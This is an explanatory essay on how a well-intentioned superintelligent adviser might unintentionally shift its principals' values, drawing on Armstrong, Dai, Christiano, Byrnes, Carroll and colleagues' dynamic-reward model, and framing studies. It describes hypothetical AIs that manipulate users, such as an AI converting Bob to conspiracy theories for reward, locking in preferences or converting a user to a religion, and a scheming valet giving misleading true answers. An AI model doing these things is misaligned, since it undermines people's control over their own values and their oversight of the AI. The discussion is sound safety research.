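# Unintended value drift in principals advised by a well-intentioned superintelligence

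## What the problem is and where the idea came from

Unintended value drift under AI advice is a problem in the theory of AI safety. It concerns a small group of people who direct a superintelligent AI system, one that far outperforms the best human experts at almost any intellectual task, and ask it for advice. The system is honest, does what the group asks and has no goal of its own about what they should come to value. Its advice may still change their values. The system has to choose how to word each question and which options to present first, and it will express some considerations better than others. All of this can affect people's judgements. If the group controls a great deal, a change in its members' values could matter more than any particular mistake in the advice.

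No superintelligent adviser exists, so the arguments rest on thought experiments, experiments with people, and the behaviour of present AI systems. Applying any of these to a superintelligence requires extrapolation.

A principal is a person whose instructions the AI system follows by design, in this case one of the small group. The adviser is that system when it informs and counsels the principals. It is well-intentioned if it is honest, tries to help as the principals wish, and does not aim for them to end up with any particular values. Value drift is a lasting change in what the principals care about that nobody set out to make. The definition covers both good and bad changes, even though the word "drift" suggests decay. Someone who reads history for a year and comes to care more about civil liberties has drifted in this sense, and few people would call that damage. Rohin Shah (2018) likewise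 writes in *Alignment Newsletter 38* that value drift, taken literally, can be positive or negative, and that he expects and wants his own stated preferences to change as he learns more.

### The valet and the photo albums

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong gives a domestic version of the problem in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018). An ageing billionaire wants to divide his money among his grandnephews. He asks his loyal valet to bring him the family photo albums to look through while he decides, but he won't have time for all of them. A valet who wanted to favour one grandnephew could sway the old man's recollections, and then his will, just by putting some good pictures of that grandnephew on top, even if every picture was genuine.

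Armstrong counts that as clear manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, though exactly where the boundary lies is disputed. Showing a representative sample of the photographs would be much better. Better still, the valet could first ask what the billionaire wants to base his decision on, then choose pictures that are representative and relevant to it.

The billionaire is the principal and the valet is the adviser. Armstrong asks whether the valet is corrigible. An AI system is corrigible if it helps its principals to understand, correct and redirect it, which Armstrong roughly describes as "being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control". The valet with the cross-section seems corrigible, because his employer can ask why he picked these pictures or send him back for more.

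The problem gets harder when the billionaire is unclear about himself. Suppose he claims to care only about whether his grandnephews were kind and considerate, but the valet knows that he also likes flattery and that gentle coaxing would get him to admit it. Should the valet coax him? Should he select for flattery even if the coaxing fails? Or suppose the billionaire is going senile, half knows it, and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but is badly mistaken about what he was like then. The valet then has to decide whether to keep in control the billionaire as he is, the man he used to be, or the man he imagines he used to be.

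Armstrong then changes the request. The billionaire now wants to leave his money to a good charity, but has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good. He asks the valet to teach him the criteria and then help him pick. The valet could steer him towards effective altruism (the movement that tries to find where a donation does the most good), get him to focus on administrative costs, or appeal to his emotions. He could emphasise or downplay the claims of the billionaire's own community, and he could focus on health, animals or economic development. All of these fit the billionaire's undeveloped values and his equally undeveloped views about how those values ought to develop.

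The second case matters most for value drift. With the will, the billionaire already has a standard and the valet supplies evidence, so an outsider can at least ask whether the evidence was a fair sample. With the charity, the valet supplies the standard. The billionaire has no earlier, settled view against which anyone could check whether the valet taught him fairly, and he will later judge the teaching by criteria he learned from it.

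Armstrong thinks an AI system could learn from examples to avoid tricking people, threatening them or feeding them slanted information, since these methods are all recognisably bad. But if the AI can convince anyone of anything in a gentle and enjoyable hour of conversation, he argues, forbidding particular methods is not enough. One would have to judge the AI by the outcome, comparing what the person now believes and values with some idealised version of what he should have come to believe and value. Armstrong concludes that an AI able to make this comparison has almost established what the person's true values are, so corrigibility adds little.

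Shah disagreed in a reply to Armstrong. For him corrigibility is mostly a matter of what the AI is trying to do, so nearly everything the valet might do in the charity case is fine provided that he has no ulterior motive. If the AI steers the billionaire towards administrative costs because that makes charities easier for the AI to evaluate, that is incorrigible. If it does so because it has noticed how frugal he is, that is corrigible. (Ideally, Shah adds, it would lay out all the views it could see him being convinced of, and ask which way of convincing him he would endorse.)

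This seems right as an account of when to blame the adviser, but it does much less to address the drift. The frugal billionaire still ends the conversation judging charities by their overheads, and on another afternoon, with an equally innocent valet, he might have ended it caring about animals. Armstrong writes that even with the partial safeguards he was working on, the most one could hope for is that the AI's influence becomes "a random walk rather than a goal directed process". In a random walk, each step goes in a direction nobody planned, and after enough steps the walker can be far from where he started.

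### Dai's question

Armstrong's post appeared in April 2018, and in the comments under it Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety and decision theory, debated with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano how far corrigibility protects against value drift. That December Dai put the question in general form, in a short post called *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, which GreaterWrong (2018), a mirror of the discussion forum LessWrong, lists under 16 December. How, he asked, can one prevent "aligned" AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values? An aligned AI, roughly, is one that tries to do what its users want. The quotation marks are Dai's, and they carry some of the argument, since he doubts that such a system is thereby safe. He saw several ways in which it could go wrong:

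- AIs could give people new powers, or land them in unfamiliar circumstances, faster than they can mature morally. Their values would then stop applying, or would give what amount to random answers.
- AIs could offer new options that some parts of human motivation can't resist. Dai's comparison is with addiction to video games and social media, in a much more powerful form.
- In trying to work out what people most want, AIs could in effect be searching for the inputs on which human values misfire.
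- They could produce moral or philosophical arguments that are wrong and extremely persuasive, and they could do this at the user's own request or in a sincere attempt to help.

Dai concedes that some of this would happen without AI, since people invent new addictions anyway. But he claims that AI would by default make it much worse, by speeding up such inventions more than people's understanding of how to handle them.

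The list is based on an analogy with machine learning. A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples and can fail when it meets inputs unlike them, a change that researchers call distributional shift. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda from the University of California, Berkeley, Plaut traces many AI safety failures to this cause and argues that such shifts are inevitable in general settings. An adversarial example is a worse case, an input that someone has searched for because the system gets it wrong. For example, changes to a photograph too faint for a person to notice can make an image classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. Dai saw no reason why human valuing should be free of these weaknesses, since it too developed under a limited range of conditions. An adviser looking for whatever its principal will like best is also running a search,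 and it may find something really good or something the principal likes but would not stand by.

An exchange under a companion post, *Three AI Safety Related Ideas*, which Dai had published three days earlier, shows what he means by values that give no answer. One reader held that gut instinct is the safety check and reflection is the dangerous part: a grand theory may tell you to kill a class of people to bring on a golden age, and your gut tells you not to. Dai replied with a computer game, running on a very powerful machine, in which a species of seemingly sentient creatures has evolved by accident. May the player shut it down? May he if he saves it first, but never plans to resume? What if identical creatures are living in other copies of the game across the galaxy? Instinct has had no training on such questions. Nor is it safe to keep the game running just in case, because if shutting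 it down is permissible, the player may be wasting resources that could have done far more good. (Dai came round to a middle position, in which instinct and reflection serve as checks on each other.)

### Doubts in the replies

One commenter told Dai that people had been discussing parts of this worry for years, such as superstimuli (artificial temptations stronger than anything an instinct evolved to handle), but hadn't treated them as machine-learning problems in humans. Another asked what the analogy added to the familiar point that people behave badly in some situations. Dai answered that it had changed his view of how common those situations are. He used to think of human failings as something like software bugs that show up in rare cases. Now he thought it likely that people behave sensibly only within a small, hard-to-define range of circumstances and badly outside it.

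Shah thought the analogy was weaker than it looks. People have explicit reasoning as well as quick intuition, and explicit reasoning helps them notice when they are out of their depth. It has also worked well in environments very different from those in which humans evolved, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to the ones they were trained on. Dai accepted that reasoning and intuition can check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. But both can be wrong in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already wanted to believe, and a strong conviction from one can override the other. People fall for cults and conspiracy theories despite this check, even though only human ingenuity produced them. Dai expected the check to work less well against anything that searches harder for ways around it. Shah agreed on balance that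 persuasive but wrong arguments of this kind probably exist, though he found the case less obvious.

A different commenter asked how a value system could be wrong about itself. An image classifier can be wrong because there is a fact about what the picture shows, but if a person's values are the standard, there seems to be nothing for them to be wrong about. He added that he expected to be indifferent between two completely alien situations, not to rank them at random. Dai admitted that he had no formal answer, but pointed to an intuition that some values are more arbitrary than others. A value that someone holds because a cosmic ray hit his brain has less claim on him than one he has held since childhood or can justify philosophically, and a value that comes from extrapolating at random to unfamiliar situations seems more like the first kind. This intuition is hard to dismiss, but anyone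 who rejects it can still describe value drift and will have trouble explaining why it would be bad.

The same commenter raised what is probably the most natural objection. If the principals don't want their values corrupted, and a forum user could foresee the danger in 2018, surely a superintelligence will foresee it too and avoid it. Dai replied that some principals won't care about the problem, and under some designs their AI won't care either. Dai also argued that even when principals care a great deal, their AI will face many choices it can't make for them, and it may not know how to ask them without changing what they think. If it is very cautious, it will stall or settle for poor options that seem safe. If it is less cautious, it may corrupt the principals' values while trying hard not to.

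None of this involves measurement. Dai argued from an analogy, and in a later comment he wished for research that would give some empirical evidence of how serious the problem is. He was still raising the problem in November 2025, when he gave "human-AI safety" its own heading in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list of problems he had tried to get others to see.

### Three principals and one resource

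This problem is easy to confuse with three better-known dangers. An AI with a hidden goal deceives its principals to reach it, which a well-intentioned adviser by definition does not do. An AI that flatters tells people what they would like to hear, so its fault is dishonesty. An AI that someone has told to persuade, unlike the well-intentioned adviser, has an aim about what its listeners should think. The second of Dai's "two neglected problems" is an example of this last danger, in which people use their AIs to influence other people's values for their own benefit.

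To see what remains without all of these, suppose three principals share a superintelligent adviser and have just gained a vast new resource, such as an energy supply many times larger than the world's current use. They can devote it to the welfare of people alive today (A), to exploration and knowledge (B), or to a reserve for later generations (C). All three principals care about A, B and C, but they have never had to rank them, and they hold any initial leanings loosely. They ask the adviser which to choose.

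They are asking partly for facts, such as how many lives A would save or how long the reserve in C would last. But they are also like the billionaire who wanted to learn what makes a charity good. They need a way to weigh a life saved this year against a discovery, or against the security of people who won't be born for five centuries, and they hope the adviser will help them find one. Nobody has ever made a choice this large, so if Dai is right about human values, the three have little reason to trust their first reactions to what the adviser tells them.

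## Why good intentions do not remove influence

The adviser has to tell the three principals something. It could start with the people whom option A would save this year. It could describe a trustee who spends money left to a child, and ask whether anyone alive today is in the same position. It could point out that much of the medicine A would pay for came from research that nobody expected to be useful. All three points are relevant and could be true. A person with loosely held views might lean towards A, C or B depending on which point made the strongest impression.

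The argument that good intentions don't prevent this has four premises:

1. A question about values usually has many answers that are both truthful and helpful.
2. The adviser has to give one of them.
3. The answers differ in their effect on what the listener comes to value.
4. The listener's own wishes do not determine which answer to give.

If all four are true, something besides the principals' wishes determines which way their values move. It could be a goal, but a habit of explaining things in a certain way, a gap in what the adviser learned, or chance would be enough. The argument doesn't show that the effect is large or bad, and someone could accept it and still think that superintelligent advice would improve most people's values.

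### Can the adviser avoid choosing?

A plain matter of fact, such as the number of lives A would save, may have only one right answer. Asking for a complete and balanced answer doesn't pick out a single best answer to a question of value, because a complete answer may be too long to read and balance needs a standard. The billionaire's valet couldn't show him every album, and a superintelligence could probably produce more true and relevant remarks about a new energy supply than three people could read in their lives. A balanced answer could give A, B and C equal space, or space in proportion to the number of people who stand to gain from each. The second standard might give nearly everything to C, because later generations could be so numerous.

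The adviser could also refuse to discuss values at all. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (Byrnes, 2026) considers a stopgap of this kind, which penalises an AI system for any change in people's values compared with what they would be if the system did nothing. Byrnes objects that even plain facts can change what a person wants. The stopgap's proponent replies that he meant only what people want for its own sake. The AI may tell someone that a shop is closed, which changes their plan to go there, but it shouldn't change how much they care about pigs by telling them intense stories about pigs' suffering. Byrnes then concedes that he may have overstated his objection.

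The distinction works well for the shop but less well for pigs, since a dry, accurate report on how farmers keep them could change a reader as much as a story would. The rule also forbids the help that the three principals have asked for. If an adviser told them how many lives A would save but did not answer when they asked how to weigh those lives against a discovery, it would influence them less, and they would rely on their first reactions instead.

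Suppose the adviser speaks but has no stake in the result. Indifference, one of the safeguards behind Armstrong's remark about the random walk, is a way of designing an AI so that it gains nothing by manipulating people in certain ways. A random walk would be a big improvement on deliberate steering. A walker who takes 10,000 equal steps straight toward a destination ends up 10,000 steps from the start. If each step is equally likely to go either way, the walker will typically end up about 100 steps from the start, because the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of steps.

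An adviser with no motive to steer its principals can still shift their values in one direction, just as a loaded die favours one face. The shifts would form a random walk only if they were independent of each other, and the lack of a motive doesn't guarantee that. If the adviser finds one type of argument slightly easier to put into words, it will lean the same way in every conversation, and the principals' values will drift steadily in a direction that nobody chose.

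### Does the choice wash out?

The answer people hear first may not matter much. They can keep thinking, ask for the other side and correct themselves, so they may reach the same conclusion either way. How far people can rely on this became the main question in a debate over another thought experiment.

The followers of a wise, charismatic messiah might drink poison if he thought it was a good idea, even if he were sincerely devoted to them. He could listen to their criticism, try to improve, be open about his intentions, and help them understand what they want better than they could on their own. They would probably call him corrigible, but he could still have this much influence over them.

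In one hypothetical case, a corrigible AI rescues the world from chaos, cures diseases and lets people move into a virtual world, where they ask it to make life wonderful. Some years later, the people there have all decided to spend eternity in blissful meditation. The last moral philosopher on Earth notices that wild animals are still suffering and asks the AI whether the others would have wanted to help. The AI agrees that they probably would have, if they had thought about it before they began meditating. They never did, and now they would strongly disapprove of any interruption. People had trusted the AI's judgement at every step, and their trust had made the AI comfortable relying on its own judgement.

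One critic did not see how the problem could arise. The critic argued that an AI choosing its behaviour to affect people is doing what corrigibility excludes, while an AI that takes whichever action its user would most approve of when shown it has nothing left to decide. The story's author replied that the user's present approval leaves many choices open. Someone told to keep an infant alive in the wilderness without otherwise affecting it would still shape the child in countless ways, and the instruction would not settle which ones. Another participant imagined a user who asks his AI to help him survive. The AI converts him to a religion because a congregation would support him, and whoever oversees the AI takes this for ordinary religious education.

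The critic is right that the instruction singles out an action, but the action also has effects that don't count toward its score under the instruction. The religious convert gets the support group the AI was looking for, but he also gets a new view of the universe that the AI wasn't trying to give him.

The story's author said that the robustness of human reflection was a crux, meaning a point that would change the author's mind about the whole question. If people who think things over reliably reach sound conclusions, approval at each step should keep them more or less on course. If they don't, a series of suggestions, each of which they accept gladly, could take them almost anywhere. The story can't settle which is true, because its author chose the ending. (The author also withdrew a claim that such an AI would have an incentive to turn people into yes-men.)

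### Asking the adviser what it is trying to do

In the comments under Armstrong's post, Paul Christiano made the best-known attempt to show that the principals' own wishes could settle which answer the adviser should give. He agreed that nobody had yet defined corrigibility precisely, but he argued that one can judge an AI by what it is trying to achieve, not only by the surface of its behaviour or its long-term results.

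Christiano imagines an AI that talks to him in order to make him value something, X. He wouldn't want it to do this without his knowledge, even if he enjoyed the conversation. So he asks, "What are you trying to achieve in this conversation?" If the AI answers that it wants him to believe X, he tells it that it has misunderstood him and should be careful about influencing his beliefs in ways he doesn't endorse, and it changes its behaviour. If it lies, it has to keep its other answers consistent with the lie as he asks more questions. This questioning should in principle distinguish an AI that behaves corrigibly from one engaged in elaborate deception, with few unclear cases in between.

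This is why Christiano describes corrigibility as a basin of attraction. A ball released anywhere on the side of a basin rolls towards the bottom. In the same way, an AI that is only roughly corrigible would help its user find and correct its remaining faults.

Armstrong thought this was better than earlier versions of corrigibility, but of little use to the billionaire who wants to learn what makes a charity good. He also pointed out that true answers can easily mislead. A scheming valet asked about his aims could truthfully say that he was there to do his best to help his employer write his will.

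Wei Dai's objection applies even to an AI that is not scheming. In his example, the AI openly and sincerely tells the user that, on its best understanding of moral philosophy, there is a high probability that he should value X. It offers to set aside some time to go through the most important arguments for and against. But its understanding is biased, and it gives some types of argument too much weight and others too little. It also tries to present the arguments as understandably as it can, which has the side effect of making them very convincing. The user can ask as many questions as he likes, get honest answers to all of them, and still be persuaded of a wrong X.

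For the three principals, X might be caring much more about later generations. The adviser isn't trying to make them care more, so it reports no such aim. If a principal asks why the adviser finds an argument strong, it will explain sincerely, but the explanation will rely on the same skewed sense of what makes arguments strong. Christiano's questions are meant to detect an aim or an inconsistency, and here there is neither.

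Dai then asked whom the AI is supposed to be corrigible to. If it defers to the user as he was at the start, there is no basin of attraction, because once the AI has talked him into a wrong belief, nothing pushes the AI back towards his original one. If it defers to the user as he is now, there may be a basin around his current values, but the AI's conversation can change those values, and a perfectly corrigible AI will then follow the new ones.

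Christiano chose the current user without hesitation, and accepted that the user, the AI or anything else in the world could shift the basin. He wrote that the goal is for the AI to move the user's values "in the way that the user wants", so that people are no worse off than with normal reflection. People who have to answer a moral question in a hurry may get it wrong with or without help, and he wasn't hoping for an AI that removes that possibility. An AI can recognize this too and be cautious about irreversible commitments.

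Dai said he was not asking for this either. He wanted an AI as competent in moral philosophy as it is in science and persuasion, and preferably more so, to leave a margin of safety. He also doubted that caution about values would work well if every other field were advancing very fast. He saw two weaknesses in relying on what the user wants. The AI may slightly misread how a user wants his values to develop, and small errors could compound. The user may also have only a vague idea of how he wants them to develop, in which case the outcome depends largely on what the AI tends to do when the user's wishes are vague.

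The second of these is hard to answer, and it describes the three principals exactly. They can say they want a fair hearing for A, B and C and don't want the adviser to trick them. Those wishes exclude a lot, but they don't settle whether the adviser should begin with the lives or with the trustee.

By the end the two men disagreed less than it might seem. Christiano accepted that protecting people from drift caused by AI and getting competent help with moral questions were open problems separate from corrigibility. He gave them much lower priority than achieving corrigibility, partly because he suspected that past social change had changed people's values more than AI will. He also thought they were part of a wider problem, that AI may be better at tasks with fast feedback than at tasks with slow feedback. Feedback in moral philosophy is extremely slow, since it may take centuries for anyone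 to find a mistake.

### Can a good explainer be indifferent?

Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI systems with brain-like motivations, rejects the idea that an adviser might escape the difficulty by caring only about giving relevant information and not about what its listeners end up wanting. He thinks the idea has a lot going for it, and it matches the ordinary sense that advice becomes manipulation when the speaker has designed it to produce a certain desire. His objection is based on what explaining involves.

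For Byrnes the most important use of a very capable AI is to work out true and important things about the world and explain them to people. Anyone who has taught a difficult subject knows that this takes more than reciting it. The teacher notices where the student is confused, thinks about why, and tries another example. Byrnes wants an AI like a "disagreeable nerd" who really minds whether people have understood. But an AI of this kind plans its words for their effect on somebody's mind. The intended effect is on beliefs, and beliefs and desires are entangled. He concludes that a brain-like AI can't successfully explain something novel and unintuitive "without caring whether the person winds up understanding it". (He limits the claim to AI of that kind and offers no view on language models.)

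A commenter proposed a compromise in which the AI tries to help people fully understand the evidence and arguments, without trying to steer their conclusions. If they understand an argument and still dismiss it because of some bias, the AI leaves it there. Another compromise would let the AI influence beliefs only on questions people have asked it, without regard to what the answers might lead to later. If it wants to warn them about something further ahead, it should do so openly, for example by leaving a note with its reasons, rather than slant the discussion.

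Both proposals describe a well-intentioned adviser better than indifference does, and both would rule out much steering. But an adviser that aims only to help its listeners understand still has to choose which arguments they should understand first and best. It is also hard to separate understanding a moral argument from being moved by it. Someone who can recite the case for caring about people born five centuries from now, but has never pictured any of them, may not have understood it. An adviser that helps her picture them has probably changed how much she cares.

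A third reader raised a problem much like Dai's. A sincere believer in a conspiracy theory also wants his listeners to understand, notices where they are confused and tries to explain better. The reader asked how the nerd could tell, from his own perspective, that he isn't the conspiracy theorist.

A more hopeful suggestion was that the user give the AI a standing instruction not to influence him in any way he would count as manipulation, and to report borderline cases for him to rule on. Its proponent called this solution decent but not perfect, which seems fair. The reports would show the user the AI's larger choices, but they can't cover every choice of word or example. They also can only include cases the AI recognises as borderline, so the adviser in Dai's story would have had nothing to report.

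### A model in which preferences change

The debate so far has relied on words like "wants" and "values" without saying which wants count once a person's wants start to change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. In its opening example, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. The example raises the question of whether the assistant should follow her earlier instruction or her later one.

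Researchers usually represent an AI's task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the AI takes an action, the world moves from one state to another, and a reward function assigns the result a number. The AI looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximizes total reward on average. The reward function represents what the person wants, and it never changes.

In a dynamic reward Markov decision process it can. The model has five parts:

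- a set of states of the world, S;
- a set of "cognitive states" of the person, Θ, where a cognitive state θ covers anything that affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions;
- a set of actions, A;
- a transition rule, T, which gives the probability of each next state of the world and each next cognitive state, depending on the present ones and on the AI's action;
- a reward function R_θ for every cognitive state θ.

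The same person can score the same event differently at different times. This causes no difficulty if one policy is best by the standards of every cognitive state she could reach. Otherwise, the situation is what Carroll and colleagues call normatively ambiguous, and someone has to decide which of her reward functions the AI should serve.

The main example concerns Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his natural state if the AI then does nothing. He scores exposure at −100 in his natural state and +100 as a conspiracy theorist. No policy satisfies both versions of Bob, because his natural self would want the AI never to show him such material, even if he became a believer, while his converted self would want it always to do so, even if he stopped believing.

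Suppose that the AI maximises reward as Bob feels it at each moment, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. The first exposure to conspiracy theories scores −100 because natural Bob judges it. Converted Bob judges every later exposure and awards 100. Over H steps of constant exposure, the total is −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100(H − 2), which is zero after two steps and 800 after ten. If the AI's horizon (how far ahead it counts rewards) is longer than two steps, its best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted. The AI can reach this policy by trying to satisfy Bob, without any aim of spreading conspiracy theories, because he is easier to satisfy once converted.

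Scoring everything by the reward function Bob had at the start keeps the AI from influencing him only if he starts in his natural state. Every exposure then counts as −100, and the AI leaves him alone. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns what he wants, every exposure permanently counts as +100. Should he return to his natural state by chance, the best policy under this scoring is to convert him back, against his present wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences from time to time may not help, because a Bob whom the AI has kept converted may ask for more exposure.

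Scoring by the initial reward function doesn't even guarantee that the person's values stay the same. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has a great ambition to become a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. An AI that serves his initial wishes encourages him until he becomes one. Living as a poet makes him averse to being one, but the AI keeps encouraging him, even though he now scores each further step at −10.

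Bob's case looks easy because most readers think that conspiracy theories are bad for him, but that judgement isn't part of the numbers. If the conspiracy theories were replaced with a difficult kind of music, the same −100 and +100 would describe a man who hated it at first and learned to love it. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with their own alternative stories, and suggest that the right objective may sometimes be impossible to determine from a model's formal structure.

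Changing how far ahead an AI plans does not reliably remove its incentive to influence people. One proof covers a simple class of cases, in which a person has two possible reward functions and can't return from the second to the first. If influencing the person leads to a high enough long-run average reward, compared with the best the AI could do without influence, then an AI that maximises real-time reward will have an incentive to influence them once its horizon is long enough. This is a reason to keep AI systems short-sighted, but a short horizon can also encourage influence. Clickbait earns a click today and loses the user's trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while a more far-sighted one may not.

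Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all.

| Objective | Whose judgement the AI serves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step, as she is then | Often makes influence pay, as with Bob |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, looking back over everything | Ignores all her earlier selves, so the AI has a free hand to influence her |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock her values in, and can still push her away from them and leave her dissatisfied |
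| Natural shifts reward | That of the selves she would probably have had without the AI | Gives up on helping her improve beyond that, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, provided that her values develop just as they would have without the AI | Also gives up on such improvement, and often allows the AI to do nothing at all |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the present step, with no regard for later ones | Still rewards quick influence such as clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
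| Privileged reward | That of one reward function chosen as the correct one | Someone has to choose it, and serving it can still push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | That of every self she could become | Often allows the AI to do nothing at all |

The last one, "UD", stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy has this property if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. Among these policies, the AI chooses one that it couldn't improve for any of her possible selves without making it worse for another. So it may influence her only if all those selves agree that the influence does no harm. In Bob's case, his possible selves agree on nothing, so the AI has to stay idle.

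Some of these objectives resemble what developers already do. Carroll and colleagues compare real-time reward with recommender systems that maximise clicks. They compare final reward with the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people judge answers after reading them, so an answer can score well by flattering them or hiding something. They find that each of the eight objectives either leads to undesirable influence in some cases or is too cautious to be practical. They don't consider the problem hopeless, since people often help each other acceptably without a theory of whose wishes count.

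The examples are deliberately tiny. They prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would. The model also assumes that the AI knows exactly how each action would change the person. Carroll and colleagues think this strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty remains even with full knowledge. Applying these results to a group with a superintelligent adviser is an extrapolation. Under the initial-reward objective, the adviser would serve the loose leanings that the three principals wanted its help to improve. Under ParetoUD, it could probably correct a miscalculation that would spoil A, B and C alike, but it probably couldn't help a principal weigh A against C if she might come to care most about either.

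The reward functions score what happens in the world, but they don't directly score a change from one reward function to another. So a person who would mind being talked into a view, but wouldn't mind reasoning her way to it, can express that preference only indirectly. Christiano's answer to Dai depends on this kind of preference.

The other omission is influence that serves no objective. Carroll and colleagues say they focus mainly on avoiding undesired influence as a side effect, but the objective rewards most of the side effects they analyse. For example, the AI scores higher if it converts Bob, even though nobody asked it to. The paper's definitions also allow for influence without an incentive. A policy influences someone if her values develop differently under it than they would if the AI did nothing, but an objective creates an incentive to influence her only if every optimal policy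 does so.

Suppose that the adviser has two explanations of the reserve for later generations, and that every self the listener could become would give both a score of 10. The first explanation leaves her values alone, and the second makes her care more about C. Both are optimal, so the adviser has no incentive to influence her, but it still does if it happens to give the second. Now suppose that every good explanation shifts her values somewhat, some towards B and others equally far towards C. By the definition, the adviser now has an incentive to influence her, but both directions score equally under the objective. The direction therefore depends on whatever breaks the tie, which could be as slight as the adviser's usual phrasing.

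## Framing: how the wording of advice shifts judgement

Phrasing alone can change a judgement. Suppose the three principals ask for a short briefing on option C, the reserve for later generations. The adviser forecasts that people will run short of energy in four of the next ten centuries without the reserve, and in one with it. It also calculates that option A would save 50 million people alive today who will otherwise die early. It could write:

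> With the reserve, people will have enough energy in nine of the next ten centuries, up from six. But people alive today would miss out on option A, which would give 50 million of them longer lives.

Or it could write:

> Even with the reserve, people will run short of energy in one of the next ten centuries, down from four without it. The reserve will also result in 50 million early deaths among people alive today, all of which option A would prevent.

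Both briefings are accurate, and anyone who reads one can work out the other. Framing means presenting the same facts in one wording or context rather than another. These two differ mostly in their reference point, the situation against which the reader measures gains and losses. In the first briefing, the reference point is the position of people today, so A looks like a bonus they could do without. In the second, it is a world in which A goes ahead, so choosing C looks like taking away 50 million lives.

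The adviser also chooses the unit, the category and the comparison. It can describe the same forecast as a 75% cut in centuries of shortage or a 50% rise in secure ones. If it calls the reserve insurance, readers will ask how likely the disaster is. If it calls the reserve an inheritance, they may ask whether the heirs will need the money. It can compare fifty million with the number of people who die worldwide in a year, which is larger, or with the population of Canada, which is smaller.

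An adviser can come close to neutral wording for a single fact by giving both halves, such as nine centuries secure and one short. But a briefing contains many facts, each with several possible baselines, units and comparisons, and it can't include them all. There may also be no neutral baseline, because the choice of baseline is part of the moral question the three principals asked for help with. Even today's world, which seems a natural baseline, would be rejected by a principal who thinks the group already owes the resource to the living.

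### The disease problem

The standard demonstration comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 students chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain programme. A second group read the same two options described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain programme.

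On average, each programme saves 200 people and loses 400, so the arithmetic gives no reason to switch. Tversky and Kahneman explain the switch by proposing that people feel outcomes as changes from a reference point, and that each further life adds less to the feeling than the one before. If, for illustration, the strength of the feeling is the square root of the number of lives, saving 200 people for certain feels like √200, or about 14. A one-third chance of saving 600 feels like a third of √600, or about 8, so the certain option feels better. When the outcomes are counted as losses, 400 certain deaths feel like −20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths feels like about −16, so the gamble feels better.

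People also tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. FORRT's *Framing Effect*, a chapter in an open textbook, gives the example of losing €20 and finding €20. But in this calculation, that extra weight would multiply both loss figures by the same factor, without changing their order. The reversal happens because each additional life has less effect than the one before, combined with the change of reference point.

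Researchers have repeated the experiment many times, and the effect usually appears, though its size varies. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), students could open cards with more information before they decided. Those who opened one card or none showed a 19-point gap between the two wordings, and those who opened more showed no clear gap. The extra information may have protected them, or the students who chose to read more may have been less sensitive to wording anyway. Each topic also appeared in only one wording, so differences between topics could have affected the results.

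Researchers also dispute whether the framing effect is a mistake. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the first programme is better than the alternative in one wording and worse in the other, so people who switch are being sensible. This is a problem for a trusted adviser, because principals who believe that a superintelligence chooses its words carefully have some reason to treat "50 million early deaths" as a hint that it is worried about those deaths. They could then read a recommendation into a sentence that the adviser meant as a plain report.

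### Philosophers as test subjects

The way a moral problem is presented can shift the judgement even of professional philosophers, who might be expected to resist such effects. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman, found that the order in which philosophers read hypothetical cases affected their judgements about as much as it affected other people's. Surprised by this, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried again under conditions that gave expertise a better chance, and reported in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) that the bias remained.

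The second experiment compared 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, with 921 people who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of each group received instructions to reflect. Before answering, they had to wait at least 15 seconds, think of arguments on both sides, and consider how they would respond if someone described the case differently. The instructions roughly doubled the time they took.

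Everyone answered versions of the disease problem, some of which described a nuclear accident instead. On the first such problem they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the wording was about deaths, and 32% chose it when the wording was about people saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. The philosophers' gap of 47 points was close to the 50 points that Tversky and Kahneman had found among students, and reflection did not detectably shrink it. The 62% of philosophers who said they already knew about framing effects, and the 13% who claimed expertise on them, did not show smaller effects of order on these problems either.

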